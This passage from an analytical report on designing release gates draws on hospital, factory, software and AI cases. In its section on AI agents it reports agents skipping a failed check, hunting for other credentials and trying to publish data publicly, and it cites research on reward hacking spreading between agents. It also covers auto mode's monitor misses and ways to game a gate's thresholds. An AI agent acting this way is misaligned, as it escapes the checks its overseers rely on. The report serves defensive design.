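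The main design fault, then, was that nurses often couldn't complete the check at the bedside. Some computer carts didn't fit through the door of the patient's room, so nurses left them in the corridor, where they couldn't see the warnings. A stiffer penalty for skipping the check would not have fixed this. Koppel and colleagues recommended making the policy easier to follow than to work around, with rare exceptions.

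The computer records also missed many workarounds. An override leaves an entry with a reason, but scanning a copied wristband looks the same in the records as scanning the patient. For *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode-assisted medication administration in hospitals*, Van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues (2020) sent observers to four Dutch hospitals, where they watched 272 nurses give 5,793 doses and saw at least one workaround in 62.7% of those doses. The nurses knew they were being watched, though not exactly why, so the usual rate may have been higher. The Dutch and American figures measure different things. Still, a retailer that counted only the overrides in its own log could make a similar underestimate.

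Workload had the strongest link with workarounds in the Dutch study. The odds of a workaround were 5.6 times as high on shifts with at least six patients per nurse as on shifts with five or fewer. For example, if nurses used workarounds for half of the doses on the quieter shifts, they would use them for about 85% on the busier ones. A nurse's experience made no significant difference, which is a reason to doubt that more training alone would solve the problem.

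The barcode check was still worth having. Over one year at four of the American hospitals, staff apparently changed what they were doing after 23,828 alerts, or nearly four for every 1,000 scans.

### Defeated machine guards

A machine guard keeps workers away from moving parts, often by stopping the machine when somebody opens the guard. German accident insurers investigated how often workers defeat these guards, such as by removing them or bridging a switch. The full report is *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006), and *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) summarizes it in English.

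In 940 questionnaires, safety experts estimated that workers in metalworking companies had permanently defeated 14% of guards and temporarily defeated another 23%. The researchers also examined 202 actual cases and found that some machines had modes that nobody could use with the guard working. For example, a worker who is adjusting a tool may need to watch it move, but the machine will not move while the guard is open. The experts mentioned setup 372 times as a mode in which tampering was necessary, and ordinary automatic operation 143 times.

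The machines lacked a safe way to do these jobs, such as a mode in which the machine moves slowly while the worker holds down a button. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) gives the same explanation and notes that workers defeat the guards on newer machines too.

Every factor in the cost model made bypassing the guard more likely. Complying was slow or impossible, and people who bypassed the guard often faced no consequences. Operators also rated the danger from a bypassed guard much lower than inspectors did.

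A later survey, DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, collected answers from 839 people, most of them safety professionals, between 2020 and 2022. Respondents estimated that guards were defeated on 27.2% of machines. This may not be an improvement on the earlier 37%, because the first survey covered metalworking and the second covered many industries. In wood and metal companies, the later estimate was 39.6%. The two surveys may also have measured different things, since the 37% refers to guards in Lüken and colleagues' summary but to machines in a DGUV announcement.

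The later survey also asked whether managers tolerated the practice. Where they did, respondents put the share of machines with defeated guards at 33%, compared with 22.9% elsewhere. The share with permanently defeated guards was 10.9%, compared with 5.7%. Tolerance probably encourages workers to defeat guards, but some managers may tolerate defeated guards because their machines can't be set up any other way. Even where managers did not tolerate it, workers were defeating guards on more than a fifth of machines, so discipline alone had not solved the problem.

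### Drug alerts that doctors dismiss

*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of computer alerts about dangerous drug combinations.

Many of the overrides are reasonable. In *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients*, only one alert in eleven gave a doctor a medical reason to act before the patient's next regular visit. But the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90% in the studies O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, so a high override rate doesn't show by itself whether the doctors or the alerts are at fault.

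*Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that doctors at one teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 warnings in the "very severe" class. They did so because the software attached this label to too many harmless prescriptions. It compared prescriptions over too long a period and did not use facts about the patient, such as heart measurements, that could have ruled out a danger. One combination of two types of blood thinner produced half of the warnings. When pharmacists reviewed overrides, they recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases.

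Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, came close to testing the compliance budget. They analyzed how 112 clinicians responded to more than 1.2 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations. A clinician's acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient.

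An extra reminder could therefore reduce the total number a clinician accepts. Suppose a clinician gets three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them, or 0.6 per visit. With four reminders, the rate would fall to 14%, or 0.56 accepted per visit, and with five, to 9.8%, or 0.49. This assumes the extra reminders cause the decline. The researchers compared clinicians and did not run an experiment, so other differences between their practices could explain part of it.

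Other results fit the budget less well. Clinicians who saw more patients per year were no less likely to accept reminders, and acceptance of six new reminders did not decline over time. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders. The evidence better fits a limit on how many demands people will attend to at once than a store of goodwill that runs down over the year.

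Two hospitals tried different remedies:

- **Sorting alerts by severity.** Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009), in *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates*, compared two hospitals that used the same service to check for interactions. One displayed severe alerts differently and did not let doctors proceed past the worst ones. Doctors there accepted 100% of the most severe alerts, compared with 34% at the other hospital. The 100% is unsurprising, since they had no choice. The result for moderately severe alerts is more informative, because doctors could still override these but accepted 29% of them, compared with 10% at the other hospital.
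- **Removing the less severe alerts.** A hospital in Baltimore switched off all interaction alerts of intermediate severity. According to *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019), acceptance of the remaining ones rose only from 2.1% to 3.9% for orders that triggered a single alert. Part of that rise may have occurred because the remaining alerts were more serious. Acceptance of warnings about duplicate drugs stayed at 7.7%, and acceptance of allergy warnings fell slightly.

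The Baltimore result is evidence against a simple version of the budget, in which removing one demand makes people more willing to meet the others. The retailer should still remove useless checks because they waste time, but it can't assume that its engineers will then give the rest more attention.

### Claude Code users who stopped the prompts

Claude Code originally asked users for approval before running most commands. Users could write a rule approving certain commands in advance, click "don't ask again", or start a session in a mode that skipped the requests. All three count as bypasses here, although the software permits them.

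Anthropic reported that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that approved commands in advance, and that this share was growing by about one percentage point a week. About 62% had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began in bypass mode.

These figures cover behavior of varying risk. A developer who approves one code-formatting tool in advance takes little risk, and the 62% includes people who clicked the option once. But many of the rules were broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every command and another 43% allowed everything run through a programming language such as Python. A rule for Python lets the agent run any program it can write, even though the rule sounds limited. The 25% is the clearest evidence of routine bypassing, though some of those sessions may have run on isolated machines where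 little could go wrong.

The cost model explains why the practice spread. Users faced no penalty for it, and they approved 97% of requests, so most requests must have seemed harmless. If a session has 100 requests and each takes ten seconds, the user spends almost 17 minutes to refuse three, and one click can save most of that time.

### How auto mode changes the costs

Anthropic's answer was auto mode, which it made the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026 and began extending to most of its Claude apps in late October. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how it decides:

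1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without a check. So do edits to files inside the project, which the user can review and reverse later.
2. A fast check looks at every other action and flags anything that might be dangerous.
3. A slower check reasons about the flagged actions and decides which to block.
4. If it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user.
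5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If nobody is there to ask, it ends the session.

Neither check receives the agent's own explanations, so those explanations can't influence the result. Auto mode also suspends broad advance approvals, such as the rule for Python, which would otherwise let commands skip the checks. These approvals apply again if the user switches to another mode.

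Auto mode makes complying much easier. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that Claude works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the old default. In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the two checks together wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, while the fast check alone would have blocked 8.5%.

The low rate of false alarms also makes the fallback useful. False alarms alone probably don't explain a session that reaches 20 blocks, so the person who then sees a request has a reason to read it. People still might not read it carefully, since Anthropic's testers approved most dangerous commands, but the testers saw those commands among many routine ones.

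The checks also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the change's history. Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise skip all checks, but arguably a step backward for those who carefully review each action.

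Users who had already set a different default keep it. The usage figures date from before the switch, so they can't show whether bypassing has declined. Auto mode also leaves a deliberate way around its strictest rules. It is designed never to approve sending private data outside the company, so a user who wants to send it must leave auto mode or run the command personally. That takes more effort than clicking "approve" and is harder to do by accident.

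Some customers choose the slower route when a mistake could do serious damage. Vorwerck quotes an engineer at Gusto, a software company, who checks each action by hand when he works on live systems. He weighs the time saved against how catastrophic a mistake could be, much as in the cost model. Anthropic selected these customers to promote its product, so they may not be typical.

### The same warning at two different times

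Facebook found out by accident how much the timing of a warning matters. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano, Fähndrich and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company first ran Infer, a program that analyzes code for likely bugs, overnight on all of its Android code. The team then assigned 20 to 30 of the problems Infer found to the developers who seemed best able to fix them, but the developers fixed almost none.

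The team then had Infer comment on each change during review, and developers fixed more than 70% of the problems, even though the analysis and its false alarm rate had not changed. A developer who gets a warning during review still remembers the code and is clearly responsible for it. One who gets a list later has to stop other work, recall or learn what the code does, and decide whether the problem is theirs to fix. In the cost model, the later warning has a higher C.

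This was not a randomized experiment, and the first group of warnings was small, but a jump from near zero to 70% is hard to explain by chance. Hospital staff also describe alerts that come at the wrong moment. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a clinician who had opened a patient's chart for a specific purpose said that an alert about updating the resuscitation plan was not a priority right then. Timing may also have contributed to the poor results in Baltimore, where the alerts appeared only when doctors tried to sign all their orders, not when they first entered a drug.

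### AI agents that look for another way

An AI agent may also meet a gate when it releases software or needs permission for an action. It doesn't get tired of clicking, but it can try many alternatives quickly. In one case Anthropic describes, a release failed a preliminary check and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check. In another, an agent that could not log in began searching the computer for other credentials. Anthropic also reports that when an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, but auto mode blocked the attempt.

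In these cases the agent was apparently trying to finish its task, as the nurses and machine operators were. But a warning or reprimand may not influence an agent as it would a person, so the p × F part of the model is an unreliable guide for agents.

Agents can also learn to cheat from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with several leading models in which agents that rarely cheated alone often did so after seeing a teammate cheat successfully. Rejecting the teammate's work gave little protection, and the agents went on to cheat in new tasks.

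If agents responded mainly to the chance of success, a visible rejection should have discouraged them, but the example itself seems to have mattered more. The experiments tested cheating on tasks, so they don't show how often agents would bypass a release gate. They do suggest that a company with many agents should not rely on visibly rejecting one agent's bypass to deter the others. It would be safer to remove the route around the gate, for instance by giving agents no credentials that work without it, and to keep records of past bypasses out of the material that other agents read.

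### Rules for designing a gate

None of this evidence comes from a controlled test of a release gate for AI systems. The Claude Code figures are about run-time approval, the Infer evidence is about ordinary software, and the hospital and factory studies apply only by analogy.

| Design rule | Evidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Provide an approved way to do every legitimate job | Koppel and colleagues; Lüken and colleagues | Analogy from hospitals and factories |
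| Make complying easier than bypassing | Koppel and colleagues; Claude Code usage | Analogy, supported by AI run-time approvals |
| Remove false and repeated warnings | Ancker and colleagues | Analogy; removing alerts achieved little in Baltimore |
| Make severe findings look different and stop only the worst | Paterno and colleagues | Analogy from hospitals |
| Show a finding while its author is still working on the change | Distefano and colleagues | Ordinary software |
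| Have enough reviewers for busy periods | Van der Veen and colleagues | Analogy from hospitals |
| Don't let managers quietly tolerate bypasses | DGUV | Analogy from factories |
| Keep advance approvals narrow | Anthropic | AI run-time approvals |
| Block agents' alternative routes, and call a person after repeated blocks | Anthropic; Vaid | AI agents, but not release gates |

People comply with a hard stop more often than with a warning, but in the Philadelphia trial a hard stop also delayed treatment that patients needed. The retailer should therefore reserve hard stops for findings that are rarely false, and provide an authorized way around them in emergencies.

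If the retailer starts by punishing bypasses, it may punish people for working around a gate they could not use. It could instead start by asking several engineers to take an ordinary change through the gate while an observer notes where they wait, which form they can't complete and which warnings they dismiss without reading.

Detection is easier for the retailer than for a hospital. A scan of a copied wristband looks genuine, but regular checks of the agent's configuration would reveal any change without a matching release approval, whoever made it. If these checks raised the engineer's chance of being caught to nearly 100%, even a penalty she valued at three hours, plus the half hour of expected harm, would outweigh the original three-hour gate. The checks would also show which parts of the configuration people most often change without approval, and the retailer should examine the gate's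 requirements for those parts first.

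## How should exceptions, emergencies and changes to the gate itself be handled?

Regular checks of the live configuration would catch both an engineer who skipped the gate to save three hours and one who skipped it on a Saturday night to stop the agent from giving customers dangerous advice. If the rules don't let the second engineer act, she has to break them or let the harm continue. Once she and her colleagues have found an unofficial way around the gate, they can use it again when there is no emergency.

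An exception can also be too easy to get. If the gate takes three hours and the emergency route takes ten minutes and a one-line reason, anyone in a hurry will be tempted to call a change urgent. The retailer can avoid this by making the emergency route faster at the time but more work overall. For example, it could take ten minutes on the night and four hours of postponed tests and review later in the week. That is worth it in a real emergency, but it saves no work for an engineer who is only impatient.

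### GitLab's exceptions to approval policies

GitLab's customers had trouble with approval policies that allowed no exceptions. Kumar (2025), in *Exceptions and bypass in MR approval policies*, a GitLab design document, describes organizations that wrote risky workarounds of their own or removed the policies from projects that needed exceptions. The design was meant to solve three conflicts:

- Policies blocked automated jobs, such as programs that update version numbers. Under the design, a company can list particular service accounts and access tokens, which are credentials for programs, that may change protected code directly. People still can't.
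- Some teams collect finished changes on a separate release branch before merging them into the main copy of the code. By then most of the team has contributed, so few or no eligible approvers remain. The company can waive approval for merges from branches whose names fit a pattern, such as "release/*".
- An urgent fix may be unable to wait for every approval. Named people, groups or roles can override the policy if they give a reason.

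Only the last of these is an emergency. Automated jobs and release branches conflict with the policy every week, so each gets a permanent, narrow exception, and teams don't have to claim an emergency to do routine work. Every bypass leaves a log entry. When a person overrides the policy, the planned record includes who did it, when and why, and the project and policy involved.

All three exceptions now appear in GitLab's documentation, but a company could easily make them too broad. One sample configuration lets everyone with the "maintainer" or "developer" role bypass a policy, which at many companies would cover most people who write code. The branch exception depends on the branch's name, so an engineer might qualify by creating a branch called "release/quick-fix" unless the company restricts who can create such branches. The bypass settings also have no field for an expiry date or a later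 review, so the company has to arrange both itself.

### Nuclear operators in an emergency

Until 1983, American nuclear operators had no legal way to depart from their licenses, even in an emergency. The NRC (1982) proposed an exception partly because of the accident at Three Mile Island, when operators needed to isolate the accumulators, tanks that inject water into the reactor, to keep nitrogen out of the core. Nobody had foreseen this need when the plant was licensed, and its technical specifications prohibited isolating the tanks. The agency also noted that operators were "understandably reluctant" to act against their licenses.

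The resulting rule, 10 CFR 50.54(x), allows an operator to depart from a license condition or technical specification if

- there is an emergency;
- the action is reasonable and immediately needed to protect public health and safety;
- no action within the license that would give adequate or equivalent protection is immediately apparent.

A companion paragraph, 50.54(y), requires approval from at least a licensed senior operator. The NRC has kept almost the same conditions in its newer reactor rules (eCFR).

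Under the 1982 proposal, the operator also had to phone the NRC, before acting if time allowed and otherwise as soon as possible afterwards, but didn't need its consent. The NRC argued that requiring consent would shift responsibility for safety away from the operator, and that the agency's staff at the plant might not be qualified to judge. The NRC would review each use carefully and might demand a written account, but it would punish an operator only if the action had been unreasonable in the circumstances. This limit on punishment matters because people who expect to be punished for an honest misjudgment may wait too long to act or hide what they did.

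The proposal excluded cases in which there was time to amend the license, and the NRC expected operators to use the exception rarely. A separate procedure covers some problems that are not emergencies. The NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion (NOEDs) for Operating Reactors and Gaseous Diffusion Plants* describes temporary violations where complying with the license would force a shutdown with no safety benefit. The agency can choose not to enforce the license condition in these cases, so the operator does not need to call the problem an emergency.

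The disagreement over who should approve a departure lasted longer. In 1982 one commissioner, Gilinsky, wanted a senior operator to decide because ordinary operators were not trained in the reasons for the technical specifications. But the NRC's draft clarification, *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), says the decision passes to more senior staff if they are available, even if they hold no operator's license. An industry template had required a senior operator's approval as well, which the NRC allowed but did not require. The template is a better model for the retailer, since a senior manager may have the authority to change the agent without understanding how it works.

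### An emergency release, step by step

Suppose a manufacturer recalls a heater on a Saturday night because it can catch fire. A retailer's agent, relying on an old product guide, keeps telling customers the heater is safe. Restoring an earlier configuration would not help, because none of them mention the recall either. The on-call engineer wants to instruct the agent to tell customers to unplug the heater, but the people who normally approve such edits are away until Monday.

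1. **Invoke the route.** The engineer asks the incident lead, who must be somebody else. The retailer keeps a short list of people who can fill this role and a rule for who comes next if one doesn't answer.
2. **Rule out ordinary options.** They first consider actions that the retailer has approved in advance, such as restoring the last version, lowering a limit, or switching off a tool or the whole agent. Switching off the agent would stop the bad advice at once, and they could do so while they prepare the new instruction. But customers would then get no warning about the heater.
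3. **Keep the change small.** The release contains the new instruction and nothing else. A planned improvement to the greeting has to wait.
4. **Run the checks that nobody may skip.** A program confirms that only the instruction has changed. The engineer tests questions about the heater and the failures that the retailer never accepts, such as revealing an address. She also confirms that she can reverse the change. At 3 cents a run, 300 runs would cost $9. The full test set and the second signature can wait.
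5. **Log it.** The gate records the exact version, the time, the reason, both people's names and every check they postponed. It does this before the release, so nobody has to reconstruct the night from memory.
6. **Release in stages.** The instruction goes to 5% of customers for ten minutes, then to everyone.
7. **Set an expiry.** The exception lasts 72 hours. By then the change must have passed the normal gate.
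8. **Review it.** Within a week, somebody who neither requested nor approved the release checks whether the emergency was real and whether a permitted action would have been enough.

If the exception had loosened a limit, the old limit could return automatically when it expired after 72 hours. But automatically removing the heater warning would bring back the dangerous advice because somebody had missed a deadline. When an exception for a change that protects people expires, it should instead trigger repeated alerts to a senior manager until the change has gone through the gate.

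### Grok's instructions after May 2025

The "white genocide" edit that got past xAI's review process went live at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, according to a company statement quoted by VentureBeat. xAI restored the earlier instructions, The Decoder reported, and announced three remedies:

- It would publish Grok's instructions on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could review every change.
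- It would add checks to ensure that employees couldn't edit the instructions without review.
- A team would watch for bad answers around the clock and respond to those that automated systems missed.

xAI did not say who had made the edit or how it had got past review, so outsiders couldn't judge whether the new checks would close that route. Its faith in openness was not new either. After users spotted the unauthorized edit in February, chief engineer Igor Babuschkin said that "the system is working as it should" (Fortune). But the edit was already live by then.

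Less than two months after the May announcement, Grok posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler." Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that xAI traced this to a code update on the night of July 7, which unexpectedly added old instructions to Grok's current ones. One of them told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct." xAI noticed the bad answers on the morning of July 8 but did not disable the bot until about 3 p.m., 16 hours after the update went live, so Grok kept posting for at least three hours after the company knew something was wrong. Disabling Grok first and then looking for the faulty instruction would have limited the damage.

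The public could not have caught the mistake by reading the instructions xAI published. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, the software developer Simon Willison pointed out that the sentence about political correctness never appeared in their published history. xAI was updating the published copy by hand, and Willison recommended updating it automatically with each release.

Some of the changes that July were deliberate. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI had given Grok new instructions to assume that subjective viewpoints in the media were biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" views if they were substantiated. xAI removed the second instruction from Grok 3 after the antisemitic posts, but similar wording appeared in the new Grok 4's instructions, according to The Decoder. Checks against unauthorized edits don't help when the company wants the change. On July 15 xAI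 adjusted Grok 4's instructions again, partly because the model was searching for Elon Musk's opinions when users asked for its own, and this time it published the details (Willison (2025)).

xAI later stopped publishing its instructions, or at least fell far behind. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), an assessment by a nonprofit that works on AI risk, still credited the company with regularly releasing the full text. But in September 2026 the GitHub page of SpaceXAI, as the company now calls itself, had not been updated since November 18, 2025. The company had since released a new flagship model, Grok 4.6 (SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026)), and the instructions had probably changed in those ten months. In April 2026 Willison (2026) described Anthropic as the only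 major AI lab that published the instructions for its chat products.

### Changes to the gate's own rules

Someone who can't get a release through the gate may be able to change the gate instead. Suppose a new version of the retailer's agent passes 186 of 200 tests, or 93%, and the gate requires 95%. The author could get it released without improving the agent at all:

- lower the threshold to 92%;
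- delete five of the 14 failed tests, which raises the pass rate to 186 out of 195, or 95.4%;
- rewrite the severity rules so that the release falls into a class that doesn't need these tests;
- add a sympathetic colleague to the list of people who may approve an exception.

Exceptions, emergencies and edits to the gate are themselves changes, and each needs its own record, severity class and approval. An edit that makes the gate easier to pass belongs in the high-severity class, because it affects every later release as well as the one that prompted it.

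The author of a blocked release should not edit the gate's tests or approve edits to them, even if she is honest. She knows which edit would unblock her release. If 14 of 200 tests failed, she has a reason to look for faults in those 14 but not in the 186 that passed. She may still be right that a test is faulty, and she probably knows that test better than anyone, so she should be able to propose a correction. Someone who isn't waiting for the release should decide whether to accept it.

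That person can try the proposed rule on past releases. If a 92% threshold would have let through three of the last 50 releases that were blocked under the old threshold, and two of those three had serious faults, the old threshold was catching serious faults. To check a change to the test set, the retailer can keep a few known-bad versions and confirm that the new tests still reject them. The new rule should go live separately, before anyone retests the blocked release. Otherwise a single approval could cover both the release and the rule that allows it.

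GitLab lets a company bar authors and contributors from approving their own changes, cancel approvals when somebody adds new code, and stop users from removing a branch's protected status. But a one-word edit to a policy can undo much of this. Changing "enforce" to "warn" makes approvals optional, and changing "closed" to "open" in another setting removes the approval requirement when GitLab can't evaluate a rule. The policies also don't check whether scan results are authentic, so someone might get around a rule by altering the results. The company needs to protect its policy files and the systems that produce its test results at least as carefully as the code they govern.

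### How Anthropic and OpenAI amend their frameworks

An AI company's safety framework governs its most consequential releases, and the company can amend it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework both describe how they can be amended.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who may propose a change | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The Safety Advisory Group, executive leadership or any of five named officials |
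| Who decides | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The legal department runs the process; material updates go to two board bodies "for oversight" |
| When the public learns of it | On or before the effective date | Within 30 days of a material update |
| What the company publishes | The new version and a log of differences | A log of material changes and the reasons for them |

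Anthropic's procedure is stricter about who approves changes and when the public learns of them. It requires the board's approval, while OpenAI's framework does not specify that either board body must approve an update or can reject one. OpenAI's procedure is better on explaining changes, because the company must justify material changes as well as list them. OpenAI also promises to assess at least once a year whether the framework is still adequate. But it doesn't define "material," and a change could be in force for weeks before outsiders can read it.

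Both procedures leave some power with people who want to release models. At Anthropic, the two officials who propose amendments also decide whether a Risk Report is adequate. The board is a check on them, but the trust only has to be consulted. At OpenAI, executive leadership can propose an update.

Anthropic's most important recent amendment loosened a commitment. Under its earlier policy, the company promised to reduce the risks of its own models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0, from February 2026, separated what the company would do alone from recommendations for the whole industry, which the company said it could not commit to following unilaterally. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. That may be correct, but any company under competitive pressure could make the same argument.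 Outsiders could criticize the change because Anthropic published it, but they had no power to stop it.

Anthropic has since amended the policy four times, most recently in July. Some amendments clarified thresholds that had proved hard to apply, so the number of amendments doesn't show whether the policy got weaker. The company also promises to try not to lower a goal in its roadmap of safety goals, a separate document, "simply because we are unable to achieve" it. This is close to the rule against letting the author of a blocked release lower the threshold, but it is an aim rather than a prohibition.

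### Measuring exceptions

The emergency log can show whether exceptions are still exceptional. Several measures are useful, but each has a blind spot.

| Measure | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Share of releases using the emergency route | Whether the exception is becoming the normal route | Whether each use was justified |
| Repeat use by one team | A habit, or a gate that doesn't suit the team's work | Which of these is the cause |
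| Later failures among exempted releases | Whether they fail more often than others | Whether the postponed checks would have helped |
| Postponed checks that fail when finally run | How often the exception let through something the gate would have stopped | Faults that no check covers |
| Exceptions still open after their expiry date | Whether temporary changes are becoming permanent | Whether those changes are dangerous |
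| Live changes with neither an approval nor an exception | Bypasses of both routes | Edits that somebody reversed between two checks |

Suppose the retailer makes 600 releases in six months and 20 of them, or 3.3%, use the emergency route. If the share rises to 15% in the next six months, the retailer should find out why. If it falls to zero, there may have been no emergencies, or engineers may have gone back to unrecorded bypasses. To tell which, the retailer must also count changes that went live without approval.

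If one team accounts for 12 of the 20 exceptions, the retailer should first check how many releases that team makes. If it makes 60% of all releases, about 12 exceptions would be expected. If it makes only 10%, it is using the exception route far more than its share, though this may be because it handles fraud and product recalls.

Failures are hard to interpret with so few cases. If none of the 20 exempted releases fails, the retailer can only rule out a true failure rate above about 14%. If three fail and the normal rate is 4%, chance alone would produce three or more failures about 4% of the time, so the retailer has some reason for concern. The emergency route may still not be the cause, because people make emergency changes when something has already gone wrong and they have little time to think.

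The postponed checks give better evidence because the retailer can run them on all 20 releases, whether or not anything failed in use. If the checks would have blocked eight, either people are using the emergency route to release bad changes or the checks are rejecting good ones. A reviewer can examine the eight to find out which. If all 20 pass, and 15 used the emergency route only because nobody was available to approve them at the weekend, the retailer should put an approver on weekend duty.
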